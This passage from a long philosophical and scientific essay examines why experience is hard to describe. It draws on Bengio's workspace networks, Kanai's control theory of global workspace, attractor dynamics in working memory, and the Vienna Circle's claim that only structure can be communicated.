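Selecting so little makes sense only if a few variables at a time are enough to say something useful. In a 2019 revision, Bengio expressed this assumption as a sparse factor graph. A factor graph breaks the probability of a whole situation into a product of smaller functions, or factors:

P(V₁, …, Vₙ) = (1/Z) × f₁(S₁) × f₂(S₂) × …

Each factor *f* depends only on its own subset *S* of the variables, and *Z* makes the probabilities add up to one. The graph is sparse if every subset is small. Suppose 30 yes-or-no facts describe a kitchen. An unrestricted model would need a probability for each of about a billion possible combinations. If 50 factors of three variables each are enough, the model needs only 50 × 8 = 400 numbers. One factor might link a knife, a fork and someone eating, just as the sentence "she was eating with her knife and fork" does.

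Bengio also assumes that most factors allow confident predictions, because otherwise they wouldn't be worth including. His example is a pile of blocks near the edge of a table. Nobody can predict where each block will land, but it may be easy to predict that the pile will fall off. A sentence can express that prediction because it involves few variables.

The paper reports no experiments and leaves open how attention should learn what to select. If attention were trained only for accurate prediction, it would always select things that are trivial to predict. Bengio suggests rewarding selections that help the agent achieve its goals, perhaps with added pressure for variety.

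### What the shared-workspace networks showed

Goyal and colleagues, including Bengio, later built networks with a workspace. They started from designs such as the transformer, in which every part of the input can exchange information directly with every other part, and replaced these exchanges with a few memory slots, each a list of numbers. At each stage, the network compares information from every specialist with the current contents of the slots and gives the best matches the most influence on what the slots store next. In one version, only a fixed number of specialists can write to the slots. Every specialist then reads from the slots, giving the most weight to those that best match its own state.

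The benefits varied by task. Networks with a workspace learned faster and became more accurate at recognising whether three clusters of dots formed an equilateral triangle. In tracking a hidden object through a video, the best workspace network scored 71.3% and an ordinary transformer 70.8%, too small a difference to show a clear benefit.

In another task, where a network had to predict the motion of bouncing balls, Goyal and colleagues varied the number of slots. The table shows how well the network distinguished the balls, on a scale where 1 is perfect.

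| Workspace | Separation score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.28 |
| 2 slots | 0.15 |
| 4 slots | 0.49 |
| 5 slots | 0.92 |
| 8 slots | 0.89 |
| 10 slots | 0.35 |

A limited workspace can therefore work better than a larger one or none, although one with two slots did worse than none. This supports the claim that a bottleneck can be a useful design feature. It doesn't show that human working memory is small for the same reason, and the best number of slots may depend on the task.

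The experiments did not test ineffability, because none of these networks had to describe its state in words. A workspace with few slots can also hold many bits. If each of five slots held 100 numbers with 8 bits of information each, the workspace would hold 4,000 bits. Conveying them at the 39 bits per second that Coupé and colleagues estimated for speech would take over a minute and a half.

Having a workspace isn't strong evidence of experience either. *On the utility of toy models for theories of consciousness* (2025) discusses a network in which two peripheral neurons connect to a small recurrent workspace. This network meets the theory's functional criteria for consciousness, though few people would think it conscious. There is also no agreed formal test for whether any given system has a workspace.

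### Where the ineffable part could be

If the workspace makes its contents available to every specialized process, including those that produce speech, people should be able to say something about whatever they are attending to. Anything they can't express must then be either detail within the items they attend to or content they never attended to.

Suppose a scene has 20 features, each with 16 equally likely values, so the full state *h* contains 80 bits. Attention selects three features, which makes *c* worth 12 bits, and the speaker has four equally broad words for each feature, which convey 6 bits in all. If the listener knows which three features attention selects, the total loss splits into two parts:

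H(h|u) = H(c|u) + H(h|c)

or 74 = 6 + 68. The first part is detail inside the selected features, and the second is everything that attention left out.

The second part is much larger but easier to reduce. If the scene stays still, the speaker can shift her attention and describe all 20 features in seven rounds. She will then have conveyed 40 bits and lost the other 40, which were all details of features she attended to. So a bottleneck in selection, like overflow, can explain why she can't fully describe a whole scene, but not why she can't fully describe a single colour.

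Bengio treats the variables selected for conscious access as partly ineffable. He counts as conscious the aspects of cognition that people can report in language, yet he thinks a conscious state is generally richer than any sentence about it, and he mentions visual imagery and art as hard to put into words. These claims are compatible if reports can be partial. In his model, each selected element can have a key, which identifies what it is about, and a value. For someone looking at a painted wall, the key might be "colour of the wall" and the value a precise position in the space of colours. Speech could convey the key almost perfectly but the value only roughly, so the speaker would know exactly which property she was failing to describe. This is my extension of the model, but it fits how people talk about colours and smells better than the idea that whole items are lost.

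Experience may also be hard to describe because each factor in a sparse factor graph joins only a few variables, and some patterns may not break into pieces that small. A friend's likeness, for example, may depend on 20 facial proportions at once. A speaker could attend to any three of them and describe each one, but no single thought would contain the likeness.

Selection could also help explain why experience seems to exceed description. In Bengio's theory, attention can extract a variable's uncertainty, or even the fact that it is unobserved, as well as its value. A conscious state could therefore include the information that something is missing. If the brain estimates how much information it loses, as Ji and colleagues propose, that estimate could enter the workspace in the same way.

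### Entering the workspace without reaching speech

So far the argument has assumed that whatever enters the workspace also gets out of it. Kanai (2026), in *A Control-Theoretic Formulation of Global Workspace Theory*, treats these as separate properties that researchers can measure. Control theory is the mathematics of systems with inputs and outputs. Kanai takes a candidate group of nodes in a network and writes its state as *z*, the input it gets from the rest of the network as *u* (no longer Bengio's utterance), and its effect on the rest as *y*:

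zₜ₊₁ = Azₜ + Buₜ and yₜ = Czₜ

A state is reachable if inputs can drive the group into it. A difference between two states is observable if it changes the outputs, either at once or within a set time. Suppose *z* consists of a brightness and a shade, and only brightness affects the output directly. If shade never influences brightness, two states that differ only in shade will always produce the same outputs. But if shade affects the next value of brightness, two outputs in a row are enough to work out both. So a detail that a person can't express immediately may come out as they keep talking, depending on how the system changes over time.

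The amount that passes through the group depends on how well its inputs and outputs match:

realised transfer = capacity × alignment

Alignment runs from 0 to 1 and is high when the states that inputs can produce are also the ones that affect the outputs. Kanai tested this on an artificial network of 64 nodes. One group of four nodes combined two good receivers with two good broadcasters but had almost no route between the two pairs. Its capacity was 2.78 but its alignment was only 0.15, so its realised transfer was 0.40. A group designed as a workspace had a capacity of 3.70, an alignment of 0.98 and a realised transfer of 3.62.

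Kanai stresses that observability is not the same as report, because a state can affect memory, attention, emotion and movement as well as speech. We can therefore ask, for each of these outputs, whether an experience is ineffable to it. For example, if a drinker can't say how two wines differ but always reaches for the same one, the difference is observable in her choices but not in her speech. However, observability doesn't measure ineffability in bits. In these equations, a difference is observable if it has even the faintest effect on speech, whereas noise in a real brain might hide that effect from any listener.

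Kanai also estimated these quantities from electrodes on the brains of four macaques. In groups of four recording sites, deep anaesthesia more than doubled both capacity and realised transfer but lowered alignment by about 9%. Strong transfer alone is therefore not a sign of consciousness. Kanai didn't test what the animals experienced or could express.

### Is unselected content experienced?

If Dehaene and Naccache are right that being conscious of something just is its global availability, content that attention never selected is not ineffable, because nobody experiences it. Workspace theorists must then locate all ineffability in the selected content, or explain it as an awareness that more is available. Defenders of overflow can count unselected content among the things people experience but can't put into words. The workspace might not settle the matter, because it is a role that something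 in the brain fills, and consciousness may be the biological state that fills it rather than the role itself (Block 2001).

Kanai doesn't take sides but separates two ways overflow could happen. A felt state might enter the workspace but have little effect on anything outside it, or it might stay in local visual circuits and never enter. A strict workspace theorist predicts that experience will come and go with realised transfer, and with the alignment and breadth of that transfer, once researchers count all the nonverbal outputs. To test this, researchers would have to choose the candidate workspace and its inputs and outputs before looking at the data. Otherwise they could redraw the boundaries until access appeared or disappeared.

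Even then, researchers would need some sign that a person was having the experience. Experiments that don't ask for a report can still leave the content of the experience available to memory and thought. If an experiment also prevented that access, it might remove the evidence that the person had experienced anything.

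## How could attractor dynamics make experience hard to describe?

Even when someone attends to a single shade, working memory might lose some of the shade's detail. Ji and colleagues (*Neuroscience of Consciousness*, 2024) propose that this could happen because many different patterns of brain activity settle into the same stable pattern, and speech can draw only on the stable one.

### States that settle

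If we write down how strongly each neuron in a network is firing at one moment, we get a list of numbers. For two neurons, the list gives a point on a plane, and for 1,000 neurons, a point in a space with 1,000 dimensions. This space is called the network's state space, and it contains a point for every pattern of activity the network could have. As the network's activity changes, its point moves along a path called a trajectory.

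The connections between the neurons help determine where the point goes next. In some networks they create attractors, which are states that the network moves toward and then stays in. An attractor's basin is the set of starting points that lead to it. Similarly, a marble dropped onto an egg tray rolls into one of the hollows, and its final position shows which hollow it fell into but not where it landed. If the marble lands near a ridge, a knock to the table can determine which hollow it rolls into, just as noise can determine where a network settles.

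David Sussillo and Omri Barak (2013) found attractors in an artificial network trained on a simple memory task. The network had three input channels, each of which occasionally delivered a brief pulse of +1 or −1, and it had to keep outputting the sign of the latest pulse in each channel. After pulses of +1, −1 and +1, for example, the correct output was (+1, −1, +1) until a −1 in the first channel changed it to (−1, −1, +1). There are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible outputs, and the trained network had an attractor for each. A pulse that changed the correct output pushed the network out of its current basin, and the network then settled into the attractor for the new output.

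A network loses detail gradually as it settles into an attractor. Suppose that every state in a basin moves halfway to the attractor at each step. Two states that start a distance of 1 apart will be 1/1,024 apart after ten steps. They will never meet, so a perfect instrument could always distinguish them. But neurons are noisy, and once the noise is much larger than the remaining gap, no other part of the brain can determine which state the network started from.

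### Counting what is lost

Suppose a network has 1,024 equally likely trajectories and eight attractors, with 128 trajectories ending in each. Identifying a trajectory takes log₂ 1,024 = 10 bits, and identifying an attractor takes log₂ 8 = 3 bits. Someone who knows only the attractor cannot tell which of 128 trajectories led to it, and so lacks 7 of the 10 bits.

The basins can differ in size. If they contain 512, 256, 128, 64, 32, 16, 8 and 8 trajectories, the attractor carries about 2 bits on average, and the average loss rises to about 8 bits. The loss then also depends on where the network settles, ranging from 3 bits in the two smallest basins to 9 in the largest.

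Ji and colleagues prove that there is always some loss. Let *X* be the trajectory and *A* the attractor where it ends. We can specify both by giving the trajectory first and then whatever we still need to know about the attractor, or the other way round, and the total must be the same:

H(X) + H(A|X) = H(A) + H(X|A)

The trajectory determines where it ends, so H(A|X) is zero. Several trajectories end in the same attractor, so H(X|A) is greater than zero. It follows that

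H(A) < H(X)

In the example with equal basins, 10 + 0 = 3 + 7.

The only fact about attractors that this proof uses is that several trajectories lead to the same one. The same inequality holds when someone rolls a die and reports only whether the result is odd or even. The attractor model therefore adds to the general theory of compression only if brain activity settles into attractors and speech depends on which attractor it reaches.

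H(X) also measures variety in brain activity, some of which may make no difference to experience. Noise that pushed the trajectory one of two ways at each of 20 steps could add 20 bits to H(X), but presumably wouldn't make anyone's experience richer. In the model, experience is a function of the trajectory, and different trajectories can produce the same experience, so H(X) is only an upper limit on the richness of experience.

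Attractors also reduce the amount of information there is to lose. A network that settles quickly spends most of its time in a few states, so its state at any moment is easier to predict and has lower entropy. Ji and colleagues point out that this lowers the limit on how rich experience can be. A brain that never settled could have more varied activity, but by their account it would have nothing stable to report.

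### From the senses to a sentence

The full model is a chain that starts with some input *D*, such as the light from a painting. The input changes the states *V* of many specialised processes, including those for vision. These states drive working memory along a trajectory *X*, which ends in an attractor *A*, and the brain turns the attractor into a message *M*. The conscious experience *S* also depends on the trajectory:

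D → V → X → A → M, with S = f(X)

Ji and colleagues allow for noise at several of these steps, but in their model the trajectory completely determines both the attractor and the experience.

They then compare what the attractor and the message can convey about the experience. Processing a signal can't add information about its source. Once we know the attractor, the message tells us nothing further about the experience, so the message can't carry more information about the experience than the attractor does:

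I(S;M) ≤ I(S;A)

Subtracting each side from H(S) gives the information lost, and reverses the inequality:

H(S|M) ≥ H(S|A)

In other words, an experience is at least as ineffable to words as it is to the settled state of working memory.

This result depends on the assumption that speech gets information about the trajectory only through the attractor. Ji and colleagues take this assumption from global workspace theory, in which activity must last, perhaps for a tenth of a second, before the rest of the brain can use it. If a passing state made a speaker's voice shake, a listener might learn something the attractor didn't carry. The inequality would still apply to her choice of words, but perhaps not to her tone of voice.

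### What if the experience is the attractor?

The model doesn't specify which features of the trajectory matter to experience. They might include the whole path or only its end. Suppose the speaker in the first example has four words, each covering two of the eight attractors. The loss then depends heavily on what determines the experience:

| What determines the experience | Richness of the experience, H(S) | Lost to the attractor, H(S\|A) | Lost to words, H(S\|M) |
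|---|---|---|---|
| The whole trajectory | 10 bits | 7 bits | 8 bits |
| The attractor and one of four variants within its basin | 5 bits | 2 bits | 3 bits |
| The attractor alone | 3 bits | 0 bits | 1 bit |

If the attractor alone determines the experience, settling into it loses none of the experience, and only putting the experience into words leaves anything out. Both inequalities still hold in this case, but the first compares the attractor with the trajectory, not with the experience, so it can't show that experiences are ineffable to memory. Ji and colleagues correctly write that richer trajectories raise the limit on how much of an experience memory can lose, but memory may still lose none of it.

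Some earlier theories support this last possibility. In *On the Computational Utility of Consciousness* (1994), Donald Mathis and Michael Mozer proposed that people are conscious of the states that persist in a network of modules, and that settling into such states helps the system by removing noise. *Qualia Could Arise from Information Processing in Local Cortical Networks* describes a similar theory by the philosophers Gerard O'Brien and Jonathan Opie, in which each experience corresponds to a stable pattern of activity in one region of the brain. If such theories are right, the passing states contain detail that nobody experiences, and losing that detail doesn't make any experience harder to describe.

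Ji and colleagues argue that if settled states are conscious, passing states probably are too, because both occur in the same circuits and differ only in how long attention sustains them. This would fit people's impression that they experience more than they can say. It would also give Block's overflow a physical basis, because people would experience states that speech can't use directly. Words could still convey something about those states, since the attractor shares information with the trajectory that led to it.

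But duration can matter a great deal. A tone that lasts a thousandth of a second sounds like a click with no clear pitch, while the same tone played for longer has a clear pitch. Consciousness might likewise require activity that lasts. People's impression that their experience is rich doesn't settle the question either, because a brain that estimated how much information it had lost could produce that impression even if the passing states were unconscious.

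### Rings and other attractors

An attractor can contain more than one point. If the egg tray had a circular groove instead of hollows, a marble could come to rest anywhere along it. Neuroscientists use ring-shaped attractors to model how a rat's brain tracks which way its head is pointing.

Settling onto a ring can lose less detail than settling onto one of a few separate points. Suppose the 1,024 trajectories end at 32 equally likely positions around a ring. The resting position now carries 5 bits instead of 3, so settling loses 5 bits instead of 7. But if the speaker still has only four words, each word must cover eight positions, and putting the contents of working memory into words loses 3 bits instead of 1. The total loss from trajectory to words is 8 bits in both cases, but more of it now occurs between working memory and words, so Ji and colleagues count complex attractors as an additional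 source of verbal ineffability.

We would expect the two kinds of attractor to produce different failures. If someone's memory for colour worked like the egg tray, they would forget an exact shade and remember only its category, much as Raffman's listeners lose the exact pitch of a note. If it worked like the ring, they could pick the exact shade from a chart a minute later but might still have no way to describe it.

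Attractors can also preserve a lot of detail when a brain has many small networks. Ten networks with two attractors each have 1,024 combinations, enough to encode 10 bits. Brice Bathellier and colleagues (2012) recorded from small groups of neurons in the part of a mouse's brain that processes sound. Each group had only one to three distinct patterns of response and switched between them abruptly. A computer could identify the sound 86.2% of the time from the groups' patterns alone, and 87.3% of the time from their full activity. Ji and colleagues cite the experiment as an example of discrete attractors in the brain, but it also suggests that settling into an attractor may lose very little information. The comparison wouldn't reveal whether the mice lost differences finer than those between the test sounds.

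In *A Framework for Conscious Information Processing*, Das gives attractors almost the opposite role. Das treats the input to a group of neurons as a chaotic system, which follows fixed rules but is hard to predict. Such a system can have an attractor with a complicated shape, which it moves around without ever coming to rest. Mathematicians have shown that, under certain conditions, the intervals between a neuron's spikes are enough to reconstruct this shape. If the attractor has *d* dimensions, each point in the reconstruction needs more than 2*d* successive intervals. The reconstruction preserves which states are neighbours but not how far apart they are.

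Das proposes that the brain makes such reconstructions and that they give mental states their felt quality. Someone looking at a park, for instance, attends to people and trees but perceives them in the context of simpler features she isn't attending to. Das is not trying to explain ineffability, and assumes the link between reconstruction and feeling. But the attractor supplies detail in this theory, whereas for Ji and colleagues it removes it, so knowing that a brain has attractors doesn't tell us how much information they preserve.

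### Do brains settle?

Neuroscientists often explain working memory with networks of neurons that excite one another, so a pattern of activity can continue for several seconds after the stimulus ends. Ji and colleagues cite reviews that report attractor dynamics in many species and at many levels of the brain. Abrupt switches between stable patterns also occur in the rat hippocampus, which helps to represent places, and in the part of the zebrafish brain that processes smells.

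Other evidence concerns conscious perception. A Necker cube is a line drawing of a cube that people can see in either of two orientations. They see one at a time and sometimes switch suddenly to the other. Similarly, in binocular rivalry, each eye gets a different picture, and people usually see one and then the other. In 2010, Aaron Schurger and colleagues found that a repeated stimulus produced more similar brain activity across repetitions when people were aware of it. In 2015, a team led by Schurger found that brain activity was also more stable over time when people consciously saw a stimulus.

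Attractors would explain these results, though a strong signal might also vary less than a weak one without settling into an attractor. The Necker cube is an odd example of ineffability because people can easily describe both ways of seeing it, and when they see one they don't usually feel that they have missed some detail. The example supports the claim that people can report the states into which perception settles, but it provides little evidence that settling removes anything they experienced.

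There is also evidence that working memory doesn't always need continuous activity. *A theory of working memory without consciousness or sustained activity* (Trübutschek, Marti and colleagues, 2017), co-written by Stanislas Dehaene, one of the main workspace theorists, develops an "activity-silent" account. In such theories, the brain can remember an item after neurons stop signalling it, for example through temporary changes in the connections between them. An item stored this way has no stable pattern of firing that could serve as its attractor. Ji and colleagues could include connection strengths in the network's state, but they would then need to explain how speech uses an attractor that is partly silent. If some working memory is unconscious, they also can't assume that everything in it is part of experience.

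Attractors are also not a reliable sign of consciousness. According to *Mapping the structure of neural states associated with conscious experience*, brain activity can also be low-dimensional and organised when people plan movements or make decisions, and such processes need not be conscious. This doesn't count against the model, which starts from states we already take to be conscious. But evidence that brain activity settles into an attractor is not by itself evidence that anyone experiences the information lost in the process.

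### Why a word does not give a location

In the model, words also fail to fully describe experience for a second reason, which doesn't depend on how many attractors a brain has. If two researchers trained copies of Sussillo and Barak's network from different random starting connections, both copies could have an attractor for the answer (+1, −1, +1), but it would generally be in a different place in each state space. The label "(+1, −1, +1)" identifies the right attractor in each network but doesn't specify where it is.

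Ji and colleagues compare this to the way language models represent words. A model assigns each word an arbitrary number and learns a long list of numbers, called an embedding, that reflects how people use the word. If "red" is word number 4,017, you can't work out its embedding from that number alone. Similarly, when Alice says "red" to Bob, her word may identify one of her attractors exactly, but Bob can't tell from the word where that attractor is in her state space. The location also depends on her associations. For example, someone who grew up with a male cat and a female dog may understand "cat" differently from people who associate cats with femininity.

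*The Principles of Human-like Conscious Machine* (2025) similarly argues that two machines can agree that a rectangle has four right angles even if they use quite different internal signals for a rectangle and a right angle, because each has learned to attach the same words to its own signals. Their agreement shows only that they relate the words in the same way.

To measure what Bob is missing, Ji and colleagues switch from entropy to Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that would produce a given state. They illustrate the difference with computer colours. Three 8-bit numbers can specify any colour, so a program that prints one needs at most about 24 bits, plus some overhead. If the colour is one of eight equally likely colours, its entropy is only 3 bits, but those are enough only for someone who already knows the eight possibilities. Bob doesn't know how likely Alice's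 various brain states are, so entropy alone would underestimate how much he has to work out.

Besides the upper limit on what a message *m* leaves out for Bob, Ji and colleagues derive a lower one. If K(Alice|Bob) is the length of the shortest program that turns the probabilities of his brain states into the probabilities of hers, the two limits are

H(S|m) ≤ average K(s|m, Bob) ≤ H(S|m) + K(Alice|Bob) + c

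where *c* is a constant. The middle term is the average number of bits that Bob would still need to reconstruct her experience *s* from the message and his own brain.

This doesn't prove that people communicate better with those who resemble them, although Ji and colleagues present it as support for that common belief. Suppose a message leaves 8 bits open, and the program is 50 bits long for Alice's sister but 1,000 bits long for a stranger. Ignoring the constant, the sister lacks between 8 and 58 bits, and the stranger lacks between 8 and 1,008. The sister could therefore lack 40 bits while the stranger lacks only 20. It is safer to infer from a large number of missing bits that two brains differ. If a listener lacked 500 bits, the program for that listener would have to be at least about 492 bits long, so the listener's brain would have to differ considerably from Alice's. Ji and colleagues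 reason this way about Mary, the colour scientist.

The upper limit may also include differences that don't matter to experience. Suppose Bob's brain worked exactly like Alice's, but its specification listed 1,000 of the neurons in a random order. A program to convert one specification into the other would need about 8,500 bits just to record the order. The upper limit would rise accordingly, though Bob would presumably understand Alice as well as anyone could. A tighter version of the limit uses only the probabilities of Alice's experiences given her message, so it might leave out the order of the neurons. But calculating it would require a way to represent an experience independently of a particular brain, which the model doesn't specify.

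No general procedure can calculate Kolmogorov complexity, and the constant depends on the choice of programming language, so it could be larger than the difference between two listeners. The limits therefore show how similarity between brains could affect communication, but researchers can't use them to calculate how well two people will understand each other.

Monnier, Adel and Dumas (2025), in *Now is the time*, propose studying such differences in real conversations by combining several people's accounts of a shared experience with recordings of their brains, bodies and behaviour. They describe two projects in psychiatry, one on interacting pairs in autism and one on family therapy. They would use mathematical models to connect the accounts with the recordings, but stress that this doesn't commit them to the view that experience is computation. Their proposal isn't independent support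 for the attractor model, because Dumas is also an author of that model. But it suggests where to look for evidence that similar people understand each other's experiences better.

### Can a brain estimate its own losses?

Ji and colleagues suggest that the brain estimates how much detail it loses. If so, an attractor could store this estimate by encoding the size of its basin.

The network could register how much detail it had lost without recovering any of it. In the example with unequal basins, settling into the largest always loses 9 bits, and settling into either of the smallest always loses 3. Because the loss depends only on the attractor, each attractor could be permanently paired with the right number. That number wouldn't identify the trajectory, so a person could know that a lot was missing without having any idea what it was, which is close to how people describe ineffable experiences.

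However, the size of a basin is a good measure of the loss only if the brain uses all parts of the basin about equally often. If a basin contains 512 trajectories but the brain nearly always takes one of two, the loss is only a little over 1 bit, whereas an estimate based on the basin's size would be 9 bits. To make accurate estimates, a brain would have to learn how often it takes each trajectory. Ji and colleagues don't explain how it could learn this, because they leave for later work the question of what trains the network.

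Conversation may be one source of training. *Wanting to Be Understood Explains the Meta-Problem of Consciousness* argues that people are intrinsically motivated to share their experiences, so they attend to what their words have left out and look for better ways to express it, and that repeated failure makes them uncomfortable. If so, a speaker could learn from misunderstandings which descriptions work badly. For example, if she asks for blue paint and gets the wrong blue, she learns that "blue" was too vague.

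But this kind of feedback concerns what is lost between experience and words. She couldn't learn from it how many passing states had settled into the same attractor, because the listener knows nothing about those states and she no longer has them. A brain might learn about that earlier loss by comparing its activity before and after settling, but part of it would need access to the passing states, at least during learning.

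People's reports of a richness they can't describe are true only if the brain accurately estimates how much it has lost, but an inaccurate estimate would produce the same reports. If a brain attached "much more was there" to every attractor, its owner would always feel that words failed, however little had been lost. The experiment with false letters suggests that at least some of these impressions are wrong.

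An accurate estimate could also mislead a person about her experience. Her brain activity might have lost 7 bits, as estimated, even if those bits were never part of anything she felt. She would then be wrong to say that she had experienced more than she could describe. She would give the same report whether the whole trajectory or only the attractor had determined her experience, so we can't use her report to determine which did.

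Experiments could at least test whether people have such estimates. Researchers could show someone a shade, remove it, ask how much of its exact appearance she has lost, and then have her try to pick it out from similar shades. If people made larger errors when they reported losing more, even among shades they called by the same name, they would be tracking a real loss in memory and not just the vagueness of the word.

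## Is only the structure of experience communicable?

When Alice says "red", Bob can't tell from the word where red is in her state space. But she can tell him that red looks more like orange than like green, and that orange lies between red and yellow. Some philosophers conclude that people can communicate only these relations, which make up the structure of experience, and not the qualities they relate. Others think there is nothing more to communicate, because a quality is just its place among other qualities.

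### Schlick's green leaf

Moritz Schlick led the Vienna Circle, a group that wanted philosophy to be as rigorous as science. His 1932 lectures "Form and Content", in *Erkenntnistheoretische Schriften 1926–1936*, start from the fact that language can report new events. A bee has only a few fixed signals, each for one kind of fact, but anyone who understands "The ring is lying on the book" also understands "The book is lying on the ring" without further explanation. The signs can be made of any material. If each position of a chair in a room stood for a letter, Schlick could transmit all of Shakespeare by moving the chair. He concludes that a sentence expresses a fact by sharing its structure.

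Schlick then tries to describe a green leaf on his desk. He can say that it is a yellowish green, bluer than the blotting paper and darker than something he saw yesterday. These statements locate the green among other colours, but a man born blind could not learn from them how it looks. Schlick calls what they leave out "content".

He presents the inexpressibility of content as a matter of definition, not a discovery. To express something is to repeat its structure in another material, and content is whatever isn't repeated. This makes his claim hard to refute, but it doesn't identify anything special about experience, since a drawing of a chair leaves out the wood in the same way.

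Schlick argues that Alice would still communicate only structure if she painted a patch of the same green in a notebook, though the patch seems to convey the colour itself. He treats the patch as a symbol, like a word. The reader learns something from it only if its green is the same as the leaf's, and Schlick counts sameness and similarity as structural.

In an earlier book, Schlick assumed that two people looking at a clear sky experience very similar blues. By 1932 he thought that the question of whether they see the same colour could only be about structure. We find out that someone is colour-blind by observing that he distinguishes fewer colours, and the number of distinctions is structural. Schlick held that any further question about content is meaningless, and he admitted that this makes most of his own remarks about content meaningless too.

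### Carnap's railway map

Rudolf Carnap, another member of the Circle, gave structure a larger role in *Der logische Aufbau der Welt* (the *Aufbau*, 1928). In *Carnap's Aufbau Reconsidered*, Friedman (1987) argues that Carnap wanted to explain how science can be objective when each person has a different stream of experience. On this reading, Carnap thought that pointing at examples can't give words a shared meaning, because it leads each person back to their own experience, so scientists can agree only on structure.

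Carnap had to show that structure can identify particular things. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Rudolf Carnap* quotes his example of a railway map of Eurasia without names or distances. To work out which dot is which city, a traveller could look for the stations where the most lines meet. If twenty stations have eight lines each, she could count the stops to the next junction along each line, then compare the neighbouring junctions, and so on. If two stations still match after she has compared everything on the map, its structure can't distinguish them.

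Carnap builds his account of experience from a single relation, which holds when a person remembers one whole moment of experience as similar to a later one. He uses it to group moments that share a quality, such as a blue spot in a certain place, and then to group the qualities into senses. He picks out vision as the only sense with five dimensions, three for colour and two for position. But he can identify green only after he has constructed the physical world, when he defines it as the colour of foliage. So even Carnap needs more than the relations between colours to identify a particular colour.

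### Newman's objection

Bertrand Russell held a similar view about the physical world, arguing in 1927 that we know only the structure of whatever we don't perceive. The mathematician Max Newman replied that this is almost no knowledge at all.

Newman (1928), in *Mr. Russell's "Causal Theory of Perception"*, first defines sameness of structure. Suppose we draw a dot for each person in a group and a line between any two who know each other. The drawing has the same structure as the group because we can pair each dot with a person so that two dots are joined exactly when the two people know each other. Neither the dots nor the lines need to resemble what they represent.

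Now suppose we know only that *some* relation gives the world structure *W*. In logic, any set of ordered pairs counts as a relation. Four objects form 16 ordered pairs, counting each object paired with itself, so there are 2¹⁶ = 65,536 relations among them. Together, these relations produce every structure that a two-place relation can give four objects. Any four objects therefore have some relation that gives them *W*, so we learn only how many objects there are.

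The same objection applies to Alice's colours. If she tells Bob only that some relation arranges six of her experiences in a ring, he learns that she has at least six. He could arrange six coins, or six unrelated memories, in the same way.

Newman argues that Russell can't solve the problem by excluding fictitious relations, which are only lists of pairs. If the objects are named a, α, β and γ, then "has a name from a different alphabet" is a genuine relation that joins a to each of the others, just as an arbitrary list could. Requiring the relation to be important doesn't help either, because we can't judge a relation's importance if we know only which things it joins. Newman concludes that Russell must allow that we know at least one relation directly, such as closeness in space and time. But that knowledge isn't structural, and a critic can ask why we don't know other non-structural things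 directly too.

Carnap tried to avoid the problem by restricting his system to "founded" relations, which people can experience. Bueno and Meier defend a version of this repair. In *Rudolf Carnap and David Lewis on Metaphysics*, MacBride (2021) compares founded relations with David Lewis's natural properties, roughly those that mark real resemblances instead of arbitrary groupings.

Similarity is the obvious relation to choose for experience. If Bob knows that Alice's ring shows which colours look alike to her, he learns a good deal from it. But he knows from his own experience what it is for colours to look alike, so he and Alice share more than structure. Newman's argument therefore counts against Schlick's claim that similarity is purely structural. Either people can communicate the nature of at least one relation as well as structure, or they can communicate very little.

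### Maps of colour and swapped colours

A quality space is a map on which the distance between two points represents how different two experiences are. To make one for colour, researchers ask people to rate the similarity of many pairs of colours. A computer then looks for positions whose distances match the ratings. If red and orange are 1 unit apart, orange and yellow 1, and red and yellow 2, they fit on a line with orange in the middle. If red, yellow, green and blue are each 1 unit from two neighbours and 1.4 from the colour opposite, they fit at the corners of a square but not on a line, so the map needs two dimensions. In 1962 the psychologist Roger Shepard used such a method on ratings of 14 colours of the spectrum, and the colours formed most of a circle. Violet was near red, although the two are at opposite ends of the spectrum.

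Such maps bear on an old puzzle that philosophers call the inverted spectrum. John Locke suggested in 1690 that a violet might look to one person the way a marigold looks to another. Both would have learned to call the same flower violet, so it seems nobody could discover the difference.

Whether a swap would be detectable depends on the symmetry of the map. Suppose four greys are at positions 0, 1, 2 and 3 on a scale. Reversing the scale leaves every gap the same size, so the change wouldn't show up in judgments of similarity. If the greys are at 0, 1, 2 and 4, reversing the scale moves the widest gap to the other end, and a person with swapped greys would disagree with everyone else about which neighbouring greys differ most. Two stations on Carnap's map are likewise indistinguishable only if the network is symmetrical.

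In 1999 the psychologist Stephen Palmer looked for symmetries in human colour space. He found that a reversed rainbow would be detectable because tomatoes would look violet. Violet looks like a mixture of red and blue, whereas red doesn't look like a mixture of anything. Three other changes might go undetected, but only if certain colour categories didn't matter: swapping red with green, swapping both blue with yellow and black with white, and making all these swaps together.

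The philosopher C. L. Hardin had argued that colour space has further asymmetries. People can distinguish more shades between red and blue than between green and yellow, and dark yellow looks brown while dark blue still looks blue. Someone whose experiences of blue and yellow were swapped might see chocolate as a darker version of the colour of lemons and not understand why everyone else found the two so different.

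But asymmetry rules out only swaps within a single set of colours. Bob's colour qualities might all be ones Alice can't imagine, yet be related to each other in exactly the same way as hers. Palmer thinks behaviour could never reveal this difference, and he calls this limit the isomorphism constraint (two systems are isomorphic if they have the same structure in Newman's sense).

Harrison (1999), in *Logical possibility and the isomorphism constraint*, denies that such a difference is possible, because nobody can coherently specify it. Van Gulick (1999), in *Out of sight but not out of mind*, points out that colour experience also depends on relations outside colour space, perhaps including the apparent warmth of red. Such relations would make swaps easier to detect, but a complete set of replacement qualities could have them too.

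In *Isomorphisms and subjective colors*, Lockhead and Huettel (1999) report that relations between colours are as similar for pigments as for the illusory colours that flickering bars produce. They take this as evidence that people with similar bodies have isomorphic experiences. Palmer could agree, since he asks whether isomorphic experiences might still differ in quality.

### Structure in the brain

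Researchers now use quality spaces to look for the brain activity that underlies particular experiences. Fink, Kob and Lyre (2021), in *A structural constraint on neural correlates of consciousness*, call their approach neurophenomenal structuralism, and require the relations between patterns of brain activity to preserve the relations between experiences. If orange looks closer to red than blue does, the activity for orange should also be closer to the activity for red than the activity for blue is.

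They illustrate this with a brain-scanning study by Gijs Brouwer and David Heeger (2009). A computer could identify the colour a person was looking at from activity in V1, the first visual area of the cortex. But colours that look more alike produced more similar activity in a later area, V4, and not in V1. So V1 carries information about colour but fails the structural test.

In *Exploring the role of structuralist methodology in the neuroscience of consciousness*, Kob (2023) defends structuralist methodology as an alternative to comparing people's brain activity when they consciously see something and when they don't. That comparison needs a reliable measure of whether people consciously see something, which researchers lack.

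If researchers identify experiences by their places in a structure, what each experience is depends on the others. Fink and colleagues call this phenomenal holism. It seems to follow that a colour-blind man's yellow is not quite the same as other people's, even if he uses the word correctly, because it is related to fewer other colours.

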